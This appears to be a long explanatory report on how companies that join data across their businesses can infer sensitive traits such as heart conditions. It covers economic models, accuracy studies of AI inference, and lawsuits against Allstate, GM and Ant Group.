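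Studies of ordinary prediction models report similar results, although they count any *interaction*, meaning any case where the effect of one fact depends on another. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) found interactions active in 78 to 90 per cent of cases in a dataset of Californian house prices, where the location features act jointly, but in only 7 to 17 per cent in two other datasets, Adult and Ames Housing. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) reports that models that treat each feature separately and add a handful of interactions can compete with the best available.

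Some of this may reflect what models learn rather than what the data contain. Liang and colleagues found that synergy was the hardest kind of information for models to capture. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that models handling both video and sound took most of their information from one or the other, even on questions designed to need both. Better models could therefore find more in the same joined records.

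Synergy is common, however, when tables are linked by shared identifiers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses artificial cases in which separate parts of an organisation hold separate tables. One table lists customer numbers and names, another lists customer numbers and purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. The names reveal nothing about anyone's health, and the purchases can't be tied to John without his customer number. Together, the tables show that John bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition, so he may be worried about his heart. The missing diagnosis matters because a monitor would be an unremarkable purchase for a diagnosed patient.

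A review that takes datasets one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes *cumulative* harm, where each step adds some visible risk, from *compositional* harm, where a reviewer would rightly find nothing wrong with any single step. The paper excludes cases where one company joins its own data, because data-protection law already examines those, and treats cases where no company ever holds all the pieces as the hard ones. A common owner does hold all the pieces, so it could review the combination before making it.

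### One business supplies the answers and another the clues

Estimating the likelihood ratios for the heart-rhythm disorder requires data on people known to have it. Without such data, the shop cannot know that 30 per cent of people with the disorder buy cuffs.

Suppose the company buys a chain of pharmacies, and 200,000 people are customers of both the pharmacy and the shop. The pharmacy's records show that 2,000 of them collect a drug for the disorder. Of those 2,000, 600 (30 per cent) have bought a cuff, compared with 9,900 (5 per cent) of the other 198,000, so people who collect the drug are six times as likely to have bought one. A machine-learning model makes the same kind of comparison for thousands of products and combinations at once. The known answers, in this case whether each customer collects the drug, are called *labels*, and learning from them is *supervised learning*.

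The shop can now apply the pattern to customers who have never visited the pharmacy, including Ingrid. This is called *label transfer*. The company had to match the accounts of the 200,000 people it learned from, but it needs no pharmacy records for anyone else. The shop would still have the model even if the company deleted the pharmacy data or sold the chain.

Academic researchers often use the same method. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe models of political orientation trained on social media users who state their party, then applied to users who do not. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) inferred traits such as age and gender from the lists a recommender system showed people. Their model learned from "contributors", whose traits were known, and then classified other users whose identities it did not have. Researchers can also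 use the known traits of a person's friends. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes a 2009 demonstration that a Facebook user's social network could reveal their sexual orientation.

Removing names from the training data does little to stop this, because the model needs only the pairs of purchases and diagnoses. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues more generally that privacy-preserving techniques protect the people whose data train a model, but the company can still apply the model to people who were never in the data. The paper adds that such techniques can sometimes even improve learning by pushing a model towards general patterns.

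### Why one person's refusal does not protect that person

Even if Ingrid refused to let the company link any pharmacy record to her account, the shop's estimate would stay the same. Economists call this kind of effect an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone outside it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models it for personal data.

In one model, a platform wants to estimate a trait of each user, such as a preference. *Leaked information* about a user is how much the shared data, including any from that user, reduces the average squared error of the estimate. Suppose two users' traits each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*, and their records contain independent noise with a variance of 1. If only User 1 shares, the leaked information about User 2 is *ρ*²/2. If User 2 also shares, it increases by (2 − *ρ*²)²/(2(4 − *ρ*²)).

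With a correlation of 0.9, the platform therefore learns 0.41 about User 2 if she refuses to share her data and 0.63 if she agrees. Refusing protects only about a third of what the platform would otherwise know. The correlation also lowers the price of her data, because the platform needs to pay only for the extra loss of privacy, which is 0.22 instead of the 0.50 it would be if the two users had nothing in common. User 2 may reasonably decide that the little privacy she has left is not worth defending and sell. The same then happens to User 1, whose data are worth less because User 2 has shared.

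Low prices for data, or people's willingness to give data away, are poor evidence that people do not care about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that data markets can lead to too much sharing when the data of people who value their privacy highly are correlated with the data of people who do not. The loss can be so large that closing the market would increase total welfare. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may worsen it. They propose that an intermediary alter each person's data before sharing it, to remove its correlation with other people's data.

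The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that users can weigh an offer for their data and know how much others have revealed, which Ingrid could not do when she tapped "agree" on her watch. It also counts more accurate estimates as a loss for the user. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) allows for gains, because one person's data can help others find products that suit them, though the same data can help a seller charge each of them more.

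Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies prices when a retailer shares what it knows with an insurer. Some customers value a policy at 3 and others at 1. An insurer that charges 3 sells only to the first group, so charging 3 earns more than charging 1 only if the chance that a customer belongs to that group is more than a third. Suppose Ingrid has disclosed nothing and has never dealt with the retailer. The insurer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she values the policy at 3, so it quotes her 1. The retailer then discloses records of similar customers, which raises the insurer's estimate to 35 per cent, and the insurer quotes her 3.

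The change can also help customers. If the insurer's estimate had started at 35 per cent and fallen to 30, Ingrid would have gained a discount. In Sun's model, customers whom the insurer already serves on good terms lose, while those it would overcharge gain. The effect disappears under perfect competition, where sellers cannot set prices based on what they believe about a buyer. Sun concludes that a ban on disclosure would eliminate the gains. Letting each customer veto the use of other people's records in setting her own price would do better. The usual form of consent covers a person's own records, so it would not give Ingrid this veto.

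Refusing to share data can even count against a person. If people with heart trouble decline more often to link their pharmacy records, a model may learn to treat missing records as a sign of heart trouble. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) proposes that a model give anyone who declines the best estimate for all people with the same basic details, including those who shared more. The company can still use the extra data of people who share it, and its predictions are on average no worse than if it had used the basic details alone. This rule would stop the company from inferring anything from Ingrid's refusal, but the company would still judge her by the pattern it had learned from others.

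### What limits the gain

The starting probability matters as much as the signals. If the disorder affected 1 person in 10,000, the same three signals, with their combined ratio of 120, would give a probability of 1.2 per cent instead of 55 per cent. Joining more data is least useful for inferring the rare conditions that people may most want to hide, unless some service holds a very strong signal.

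Label transfer can start from the wrong base rate. Pharmacy customers are likely to be less healthy than shoppers in general. If 3 per cent of pharmacy customers have the disorder, a model that applied that rate to the shop's customers would assign a probability of 79 per cent to a customer whose true probability is 55 per cent.

The labels contain errors, because a customer who collects a drug may not have the disorder, and some of the 198,000 "healthy" customers have it without knowing or buy their medicine elsewhere. Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticise another source of error that they call *proxy hopping*, where a model infers one thing in order to infer another. In one of their examples, a model uses a phone's motion sensor to infer how someone is walking, then uses the walk to infer an emotion. If each step were right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be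 right only 64 per cent of the time.

Each additional source usually adds less than the one before. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a version of this for their model, in which an additional person's data reveal less the more other people have shared. The same pattern holds for repeated measurements. Suppose several devices estimate Ingrid's resting pulse, each with a typical error of 10 beats a minute, and their errors are independent. Averaging two devices cuts the error to 7.1 beats, three to 5.8 and four to 5.0, so the fourth device reduces the error by less than one beat.

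Sources add even less when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because every device misreads her pulse when she is cold, three devices would leave an error of 8.2 beats, and adding more could not bring it below 7.1. Much of what one owner's services record about a person overlaps in this way. A search for running shoes, their purchase and a run recorded by the watch all mostly show that the person runs.

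Even with good signals, the company must choose how likely a customer must be to have the disorder before it labels them as having it. Of the 100,000 customers, only the 131 with all three signals have a probability above 50 per cent. A cut-off of 50 per cent would label 59 of them wrongly and miss 928 of the 1,000 customers who have the disorder. Lowering the cut-off to 10 per cent would identify 396 of the 1,000, but would also mislabel about 2,200 healthy customers.

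## How accurate are inferences from joined data?

The heart-rhythm example used invented rates. In studies of real people, the accuracy of inferences ranges from little better than guessing to about 90%, depending on the data, the trait and how researchers measure accuracy.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that Facebook Likes alone could predict sexual orientation, political leaning and personality, according to *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026). The 2013 models had to learn each trait from users who had disclosed it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can infer traits without that training. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that one could recover a person's location, income and education from their posts in a single pass, according to *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026). Both results rest on one kind of data, so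 they don't show how much a second kind would add for a company with several businesses.

### Five statements from one phone

A phone holds several kinds of records about its owner, so it resembles a small joined profile. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, paid 465 US adults $15 each to run an app, PRIVA-SEE, on their own phones. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, 5,000 calendar entries, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots or pictures in a folder named "private". Freely available language models then drafted inferences, and a further step picked the five that looked most sensitive, specific and accurate.

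Participants rated 48.8 per cent of these inferences accurate, 16.7 per cent somewhat accurate, and 30.9 per cent somewhat or extremely inaccurate. For comparison, Radway and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which data brokers got people's age bracket and gender right 24.4 per cent of the time.

That comparison favours PRIVA-SEE, because the brokers had to answer the same question about everyone, while PRIVA-SEE could choose something easy to state about each person. Some of its statements, such as one describing a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, would fit many people. The study reports no control in which participants judged five inferences from a stranger's phone, so it is hard to tell how far 48.8 per cent exceeds chance. Radway and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because large companies have more data and computing power. That may hold for PRIVA-SEE's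 own task, but a company often needs to answer one particular question about every customer, which is harder.

The inferences were most accurate when the model's explanation mentioned area codes (62.3 per cent) or calendar entries (59.3 per cent). Some required little more than reading the data. One participant's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, and the model inferred that the participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

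Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the errors that participants explained. For example, the model might assume that someone earned the average income of their neighbourhood. The sample may exaggerate this problem, since 28.7 per cent of participants earned less than 25,000 dollars a year, compared with 8.2 per cent of the US population. In another 12 per cent of errors, the fact was right but belonged to someone else. The model linked one participant to a horse because of photos that showed the participant's daughter. Ingrid's company would make the same mistake if the cardiology clinic was treating her father.

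PRIVA-SEE does not show what a second kind of data adds, because the models drafted inferences from each kind separately and a later step chose among the finished inferences. A few explanations do cite two kinds. In one, the model used a contact entry for a paediatric genetics clinic and the participant's location to infer a connection to a child with a genetic condition, though the contact entry alone would have been enough.

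### Removing the evidence

Khan and colleagues tested what happens to an inference when its evidence disappears. Their system, GraphProfiler, uses the language model GPT-4o to read a person's posts one by one. It stores the people, places, jobs and habits it finds as a network, linking each item to the post it came from. When asked to infer a trait, the model must cite the items it used, and the system looks up the linked posts.

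On 269 fictional users with invented post histories, GraphProfiler inferred 86.7 per cent of 700 traits correctly. Staab's simpler method, which gives the model the text directly, scored 88.7 per cent. The researchers also tested both methods on 208 real Reddit users, who had written 93,591 comments, after removing any that stated the writer's age or sex. GraphProfiler got 80.8 per cent of ages and 88.5 per cent of sexes right, an average of 84.6 per cent. Staab's method scored 92.1 per cent, though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model to read at once.

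The scoring was generous. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and in the fictional data, naming the country could count as correct when the true answer was a city. Sex had only two values, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

GraphProfiler typically based an inference on about 3 per cent of a Reddit user's posts. To test whether those posts mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose traits it had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and repeated the inferences. Success fell from 100 per cent to 73.3 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent when they deleted the same number of random posts. If the test covered both traits for all 30 users, 44 of 60 answers were still correct without the cited posts and 53 without the random ones, a difference of nine. For the fictional users, success was 66.4 per cent without the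 cited posts and 80.9 per cent without the random ones.

GraphProfiler inferred that one fictional user had a low income from posts about budgeting, part-time work and student life, although the user had never stated an income. Removing the posts it cited changed its answer to a medium income, while removing the same number of random posts left the answer unchanged.

Most inferences nevertheless held up without their best evidence, because long histories repeat the same information. Overlap between services makes an extra one less useful to an owner, but it also means that if the owner has to delete one service's records, the others may still support the same inference.

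### Playlists and film lists

Cecconello and colleagues worked with more limited data, the public playlists of 739 Spotify users. They described each of more than 10,000 playlists by 111 numbers, covering features such as tempo, genre and artist popularity. They trained models on some users and used them to predict the traits of others. They scored the models by *macro-F1*, which measures how well a model finds the members of each group without false alarms, then averages the scores, counting every group equally whatever its size. A perfect score is 1.

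| Trait | "Random" classifier | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Sport | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Alcohol | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Smoking | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The scores are low, and the "random" baseline makes them look better than they are. The baseline scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on five personality traits, with no variation between test runs. Random guesses would vary, so the baseline looks more like a program that always gives the same answer, sometimes a rare one. If drinkers and non-drinkers were about equally common, a coin toss would score about 0.5, which makes the score of 0.59 less impressive.

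More data of the same kind helped with some traits but not others. For neuroticism, a model that combined all of a user's playlists and linked them to other people's playlists with shared songs scored 0.44, against 0.39 for the best model that analysed playlists one at a time. For openness, the model that combined playlists did worse, scoring 0.25 against 0.35. Adding one decoy playlist, chosen to mislead the model, cut the scores by about 10 per cent on average.

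Zhang and Liu tested how well analysts with different amounts of information could infer traits from recommendation lists, using ratings from a single film service. An analyst who saw only the lists, and knew the genders of some other users, identified gender correctly 71.0 per cent of the time. An analyst who also had other users' rating histories and the films' titles reached 76.4 per cent. For occupation, with 21 possible answers, accuracy rose from 12.8 to 21.4 per cent. The better-informed analyst also used a better model, so the extra data explain only part of the gain. The gender figures should also be compared with the share of the more common gender in the data, because a program that always guessed that gender would be right that often.

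### Purchases and health records

The evidence closest to a conglomerate's situation comes from Meta's advertising. Advertisers can put a piece of Meta's code, called a pixel, on their websites to report purchases to Meta. Meta can then learn what kind of person buys a product and show the ad to similar people. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much advertisers would lose without this *off-site data*.

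The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram who were asking Meta to find buyers. For a small share of each campaign, Meta instead looked for people likely to click on the ad, which it can observe without a pixel. Under both methods, it withheld the ad from some people at random so that the researchers could count only the extra customers the ad brought in. At the median, each extra customer cost 38.16 dollars with off-site data. Without it, the median loss in effectiveness would raise the cost by 31 per cent, to 49.93 dollars.

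Earlier versions of the analysis gave somewhat larger figures. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) put the increase at 37 per cent, and their 2023 slides, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, put it at 35 per cent. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but advertisers lose in all three versions. Two of the four authors worked for Meta, the only company that could run the experiment.

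According to the slides, Meta kept the same information about each user and changed only the outcome it was trying to predict, from purchases to clicks. The result therefore measures the value of training on purchases instead of clicks. It does not show whether off-site data helped Meta describe any individual more accurately. Meta also still used off-site data to make its predictions during the experiment, so the total value of that data could be higher.

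The purchases happened on other companies' websites, not in a second Meta business, but an owner with its own shop would not need a pixel to learn who bought what. The slides mention Shops, Meta's own shopping feature, as a way of bringing such data inside the company. Meta has also begun using off-site activity to personalise its feeds and its AI's answers, according to eMarketer's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*, but the experiment did not cover either use.

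Economists call the gain from adding new kinds of information about the same people *economies of scope* in data. Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, estimated it by predicting health outcomes with increasing numbers of variables. Increasing the number of variables by 1 per cent improved accuracy by 0.087 to 0.132 per cent. If the same relationship held for larger increases, doubling the number of variables would improve accuracy by 6 to 10 per cent, for example from 60 per cent to between 64 and 66 per cent.

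That is a modest gain, but it is an average, and some variables add more than others. A list of prescriptions could easily reveal more about someone's heart health than a hundred facts about their shopping. The gain from buying a pharmacy depends mainly on what data the pharmacy has that the owner's other businesses lack.

### Does everything reveal everything?

Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the phrase "everything from everything" for the belief that AI can infer any fact about a person from any data. They trace its appeal to shortcuts developers take when they gather data, decide what counts as the truth and score their models. They compare developers who use whatever data is available to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

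Developers may also check a model against labels chosen because they are easy to collect. In one well-known study, researchers paid people online to fill in a depression questionnaire and classed them as depressed or healthy based on their answers. They then trained a model to tell the two groups apart by the colours in their Instagram photos. The model learned to predict questionnaire results, which is easier than diagnosing depression, for which a clinician would also take a medical history and interview the patient.

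Accuracy scores cannot fix these weaknesses. One model inferred Americans' political party from their faces with 72 per cent accuracy, but Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that nobody can say whether this is high enough. Developers also usually choose their own test data. By contrast, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a database to which more than 50,000 structural biologists had contributed since 1971, so its developers had carefully established facts to work from.

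The newer studies support much of this critique. They found that some data reveal much more than others. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only the posts that GraphProfiler had cited for a Reddit user, it inferred the trait correctly in 51.9 per cent of cases, compared with 7.5 per cent when they gave it the same number of random posts. Playlists revealed little about where people lived, while PRIVA-SEE did well with plainly relevant records, such as medical appointments.

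AI systems inferred the age and sex of Reddit users with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy, even though the researchers had removed comments that stated either. But age and sex are simple facts, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI can infer depression or political orientation, the cases that worry Engelmann and Nissenbaum most.

Their argument is also less of a constraint on a company that only wants to make money. Meta's advertisers gained from better predictions without anyone having to define what makes a person a likely buyer. A poor concept of depression would seriously undermine a diagnosis, but a shop could still profit from the correlation.

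Joining data also weakens the critique because an owner needs only one relevant record for each trait it wants to infer, and each business it adds raises the chance that it has one.

### Groups and individuals

A model can be useful when applied to a group and still be wrong about almost everyone in it. Suppose one person in 1,000 buys a product after seeing an ad, and a model finds an audience in which two in 1,000 do. The advertiser's sales double. But if the model had labelled everyone in that audience a buyer, 998 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong. Results like Meta's are about groups in this sense, which is enough for an advertiser.

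An insurance quote applies to one person, but Ingrid's 81 per cent describes a group. It would be exactly right if 81 of every 100 customers with records like hers had a heart condition. The insurer's costs would then come out as expected, while the other 19 customers paid extra for a condition they did not have. Better data might separate some of the 19 from the 81, but each person's price would still depend on the group the model assigned them to.

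To check whether the 81 per cent is right even for the group, someone has to count how many of the people given about that figure have the condition. Statisticians call this checking a model's *calibration*. Overall accuracy cannot replace this check. If one person in 100 has a disorder, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but finds no patients.

### The missing ablation

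None of these studies measures what one owner gains by combining data from its own services. Most use data from one service, and PRIVA-SEE uses one phone. Meta's experiment withheld another company's purchase records from one stage of advertising. Naver tested CLUE, its shared user model, on records from its own search and shopping businesses, but it ran the tests itself and measured how well the model recommended things.

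The direct test would be an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time and measures what gets worse. For Ingrid's three services, researchers would train the same kind of model on every combination of them and test all the versions on the same people. They would have to check the inferences against independent evidence, such as medical examinations, because the models would already be using drug purchases and calendar entries as clues.

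The table shows what the results could look like for the invented heart-rhythm disorder, which affects 1,000 of 100,000 customers. It assumes that the three signals are independent. The ranking score is the measure from the simulated sensor study, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show the results if the company labels everyone whose probability of having the disorder exceeds 10 per cent.

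| Services used | Ranking score | Patients labelled | Healthy people labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Messaging app | 0.660 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch | 0.725 | 0 | 0 |
| App and shop | 0.734 | 120 | 400 |
| Shop and watch | 0.779 | 180 | 740 |
| App and watch | 0.794 | 240 | 1,190 |
| All three | 0.831 | 396 | 2,210 |

Adding the shop's data to that of the other two services raises the ranking score by only 0.037, but it also lets the company label 156 more patients, along with about 1,000 more healthy people. The ranking score alone understates how much joining the data affects these people.

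A real ablation would need several controls. Adding a service brings in more records and a new kind of record, so one version of the model should get the same number of extra records from a service it already uses. Another version should be trained on the pharmacy's diagnoses but given no pharmacy records for the people it is tested on, which would separate the value of the diagnoses as training labels from the value of pharmacy records as clues about those people. The researchers should also run the test once with the company's own identity matching and once with matches known to be correct, since false matches could hide part of the gain.

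Detecting the gain from joined data would take a large sample. Suppose only the joined model is right for 9 per cent of people, and only the best single-service model is right for 6 per cent. The joined model would then be 3 percentage points more accurate. In a test on 60 people, the typical sampling error would be about 5 points, enough to hide the gain. With 2,000 people, it would be about 0.9 points.

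The owner already has the records for such a test. Outsiders could run a smaller version with volunteers who request copies of their data from each service and hand them over. Volunteers may differ from other customers, though, and the copies might leave out inferences the company has made.

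## What harm have such inferences done?

Ingrid's insurance quote is invented, but US car insurers do set premiums using records of how people drive. Most evidence of harm from such data comes from lawsuits, which rarely establish what happened. A judge ruling on a company's early request to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Most settlements come before any court has tested the allegations.

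### Price and insurance

Allstate, a US home and car insurer, owns Arity, which analyses driving data. On 13 January 2025, Texas sued six companies in the group. The state alleged that Arity had paid app developers millions of dollars to build tracking software into their apps, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). Arity allegedly chose apps that already used location, such as the family-tracking app Life360, so that users would notice nothing new. The software allegedly recorded people's movements every 15 seconds or less, for a database on more than 45 million Americans. Texas alleged that Allstate used the data to set premiums and sold it to other insurers, as Insurance Journal reported in *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025).

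The case is only partly about one owner combining its own data, because Allstate does not own most of these apps. But the same group owned both the business that collected the data and one of the insurers that allegedly used it. Allstate replied that Arity helps people get accurate prices after they consent, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data* (2025).

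The Texas suit has stalled over where the state can sue. In April 2025 a judge dismissed the parent company and one Arity company from the case because neither is incorporated or has its headquarters in Texas, according to MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025). The appeal judges seemed split at a hearing on 21 May 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The appeal still appears to be pending, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

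A separate case, *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, has gone further. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 39 insurance customers allege that the data led to higher premiums and refusals of cover. They also allege that the software could not reliably tell whether someone was driving, so it recorded trips in buses, taxis and friends' cars as the phone owner's own driving. *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* (Holland, 2026) reports an allegation that it did the same on a roller coaster. If these allegations are true, the insurers judged people on someone else's driving, much as the company judged Ingrid on her father's clinic and cuff.

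On 3 March 2026 Judge Jeremy Daniel allowed most of the claims to proceed. Life360 had warned users that it might share their location for purposes such as "research, tailored advertising, and analytics". The law required Daniel to read this warning in the customers' favour at this stage, and on that reading it did not cover insurance premiums. He left open whether the apps' full privacy policies gave adequate notice. Allstate filed its answer in April 2026, and the court has not set a trial date, according to *Allstate Driving Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms representing the customers.

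In a similar case, General Motors enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a programme it promoted as a way to drive more safely. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 35 states and the District of Columbia. The states alleged that it had sold the drivers' data to brokers, who resold it to insurers, and that the insurers sometimes raised premiums as a result (Stempel, 2026, *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*).

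### Credit

Alibaba, which runs the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, owns about a third of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, also controlled Ant until 2023. The two companies shared data under a formal agreement. In 2015 Ant launched Zhima Credit (also called Sesame Credit), which used shopping, payment and other records to score people between 350 and 950. A high score could let someone rent a bicycle or book a hotel room without a deposit. Ant also used customer data to decide whom to offer loans. Ant reported in its 2020 share prospectus that about 500 million people had borrowed through its platform in the previous year.

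Ant's credit scores could help people who had no conventional credit record because they had never had a bank loan. But not everyone had knowingly agreed to be scored. In January 2018 Alipay users found that when they opened a summary of their year's spending, a pre-ticked box had enrolled them in Zhima Credit, Ant's scoring service, and Zhima apologised.

Chinese regulators halted Ant's share listing in November 2020. The following April they told it to end its "information monopoly" and follow the rules for credit reporting. Alibaba disclosed in July 2022 that the two companies had ended their data-sharing agreement and would negotiate any further sharing case by case. In 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, roughly a billion dollars, for violations that included consumer protection failures. The regulators were also concerned about financial risk and competition, so their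 actions do not show how much harm the scores did.

It is therefore well established that the companies shared data and that Ant scored people for credit. It is not known how many people lost a loan because of a wrong inference, or borrowed more than they could repay because the model had picked them out. In South Korea, Alipay used data about customers of the payment service Kakao Pay to build a scoring model, which raises the question of what should happen to such a model.

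### Work

Cases in which an owner used its customers' data to hire, dismiss or manage its own workers are hard to find. The nearest example is Castlight Health, a contractor that provided health services to large US employers. In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Castlight was predicting which of their employees might become pregnant. It looked for women who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions or had searched for fertility information in its app, and also considered their age and their children's ages. Castlight then sent those women advice about prenatal care. It gave employers totals without names, and withheld the totals for small groups.

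The prediction was a real use of joined data, but the report did not show that anyone lost a job or a promotion. Still, many employees tell their manager about a pregnancy only when they choose to, and their main protection here was Castlight's decision to give employers only totals.

Inferences can also affect who hears about a job. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook without restricting them by sex or race (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). Facebook's software, which predicts who will respond to each ad, showed the ads for timber jobs mostly to men and those for supermarket cashiers mostly to women. The experiment was controlled, so the evidence for the skew is strong, but it does not show whether data from Facebook's other services contributed. A woman who never saw the timber ad would not have known she had anything to complain about, because nobody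 had turned her down.

### Advertising and persuasion

*A Look Behind the Screens*, a staff report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in September 2024, is the widest official survey of data practices in this field. It is based on answers to questions that the FTC sent in December 2020 to nine companies, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube, Amazon as the owner of the video service Twitch, and ByteDance as the owner of TikTok. The companies were legally ordered to respond. The staff found that companies gathered large amounts of data about users and non-users, some of it from data brokers, and shared data with affiliates (other businesses under the same ownership). Many fed the data into automated systems that chose content and ads, and people had little or no way to opt out. The staff recommended limits on sharing with affiliates.

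These findings are stronger evidence than a complaint because they are based on the companies' own answers. But they describe practices from around 2020, and the report does not measure how those practices affected any particular person.

Evidence that companies use inferences to exploit people is weaker. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook had written for an advertiser, describing the company's ability to tell when teenagers felt stressed or worthless. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The document is the closest real parallel to a shop that raises Ingrid's prices after a bad night, but it does not show that anyone used such moods to sell anything.

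### Exposure of private facts

In February 2010 Google added a social network, Buzz, to its email service, Gmail. Google inferred each user's most important contacts from whom they emailed and chatted with most, and used them to create a ready-made contact list on Buzz. Other people could see the list unless the user changed the settings. The FTC alleged in 2011 that this had exposed, among others, therapists' clients, lawyers' clients and recruiters whom people had contacted about new jobs. Some users were connected to abusive former partners. Google settled and accepted 20 years of outside privacy audits.

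Google Buzz is an unusually clear case because one company supplied the data, drew the inference and published the result. People could see what had gone wrong, so they complained within days, and Google changed the feature almost immediately.

A company can also pass on an inference without publishing anything. Suppose a firm selling heart supplements asks the company that owns the three services Ingrid uses to show an ad to people likely to have a heart condition. The owner picks people with about an 81 per cent probability of having one and does not give the firm their names. If Ingrid comments on the ad under her own name, or follows its link and orders a sample, the firm learns that she is probably in the audience it asked for.

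Some responses come from people outside that audience, perhaps because a friend forwarded the ad. If they make up 5 per cent of responses, and 5 per cent of those people have a heart condition, the firm's estimate for Ingrid is 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 77 per cent. This assumes that people with and without a condition are equally likely to respond. The firm has learned almost all of what the owner inferred, without seeing her purchase or pulse data.

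Advertisers can also gather evidence about users by running many ads with different audiences. Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, simulated this with 8,000 artificial users, some of whom had a hidden interest in health. The simulated advertiser ran 160 campaigns, recorded who responded to each, and combined the evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the heart-rhythm example. Li repeated the simulation 56 times, half of them with a higher response rate. The table gives the ranking score for five rules about what the platform tells the advertiser, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

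| What the advertiser receives | Score, main setting | Score, higher response rate |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of everyone who responds | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| Identities for some types of response only | 0.584 | 0.601 |
| Identities of a random selection of those who respond | 0.592 | 0.609 |
| Identities only if enough people respond | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| Totals only | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The leak was modest. In the main setting, the advertiser saw an average of only about one response per person across all 160 campaigns. It became at least 70 per cent sure whether a person had the hidden trait for 17 per cent of people, and this share rose to 30 per cent with the higher response rate. Narrow targeting did not help the advertiser. Audiences defined by one condition gave a score of 0.628, while those defined by three gave 0.501 because too few people saw the ads and responded.

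These figures come from a simulation in which Li's program set how strongly the hidden trait affected people's responses, so they show how the leak works but are weak evidence of its size on a real platform. The attacks Li tested require identifiable responses, so they were bound to fail on totals, where they scored 0.500. A different attack could compare totals, as when the advertiser left Ingrid out and the number of cuff buyers in a clean room fell from 12 to 11.

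### The benefits companies cite

The strongest case for joining data is security. The fraud check on Ingrid's shop account works only because one company sees both her orders and her watch's location. She would probably want this check, and would lose little if the company used her location for nothing else. But security does not justify keeping her location in a profile that sets her insurance premium, because the fraud check works equally well without that profile.

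Insurers say that monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums, Stempel reports. That is plausible, since an insurer that can identify careful drivers can charge them less. Drivers with few other ways to prove themselves, such as young people, could gain the most. But the same information leads the insurer to charge others more. Errors also weaken the argument, because a careful driver doesn't benefit from accurate pricing if the software scores her bus rides as her own driving.

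In a survey that appears to come from Arity, 89 per cent of US drivers said they would share driving data with insurers for savings (Recamara, 2026, *Most US drivers think they're safer than average, survey finds*). Most also thought they drove more safely than average, and 82 per cent admitted to risky habits, so many may have agreed to share because they expected a discount they would not get. The question also mentioned savings, while the lawsuits are about people who allegedly did not know that an insurer would see their data. GM's settlement still allows it to collect and share driving data if drivers expressly consent, so drivers who want to be monitored for a discount can be, without secrecy.

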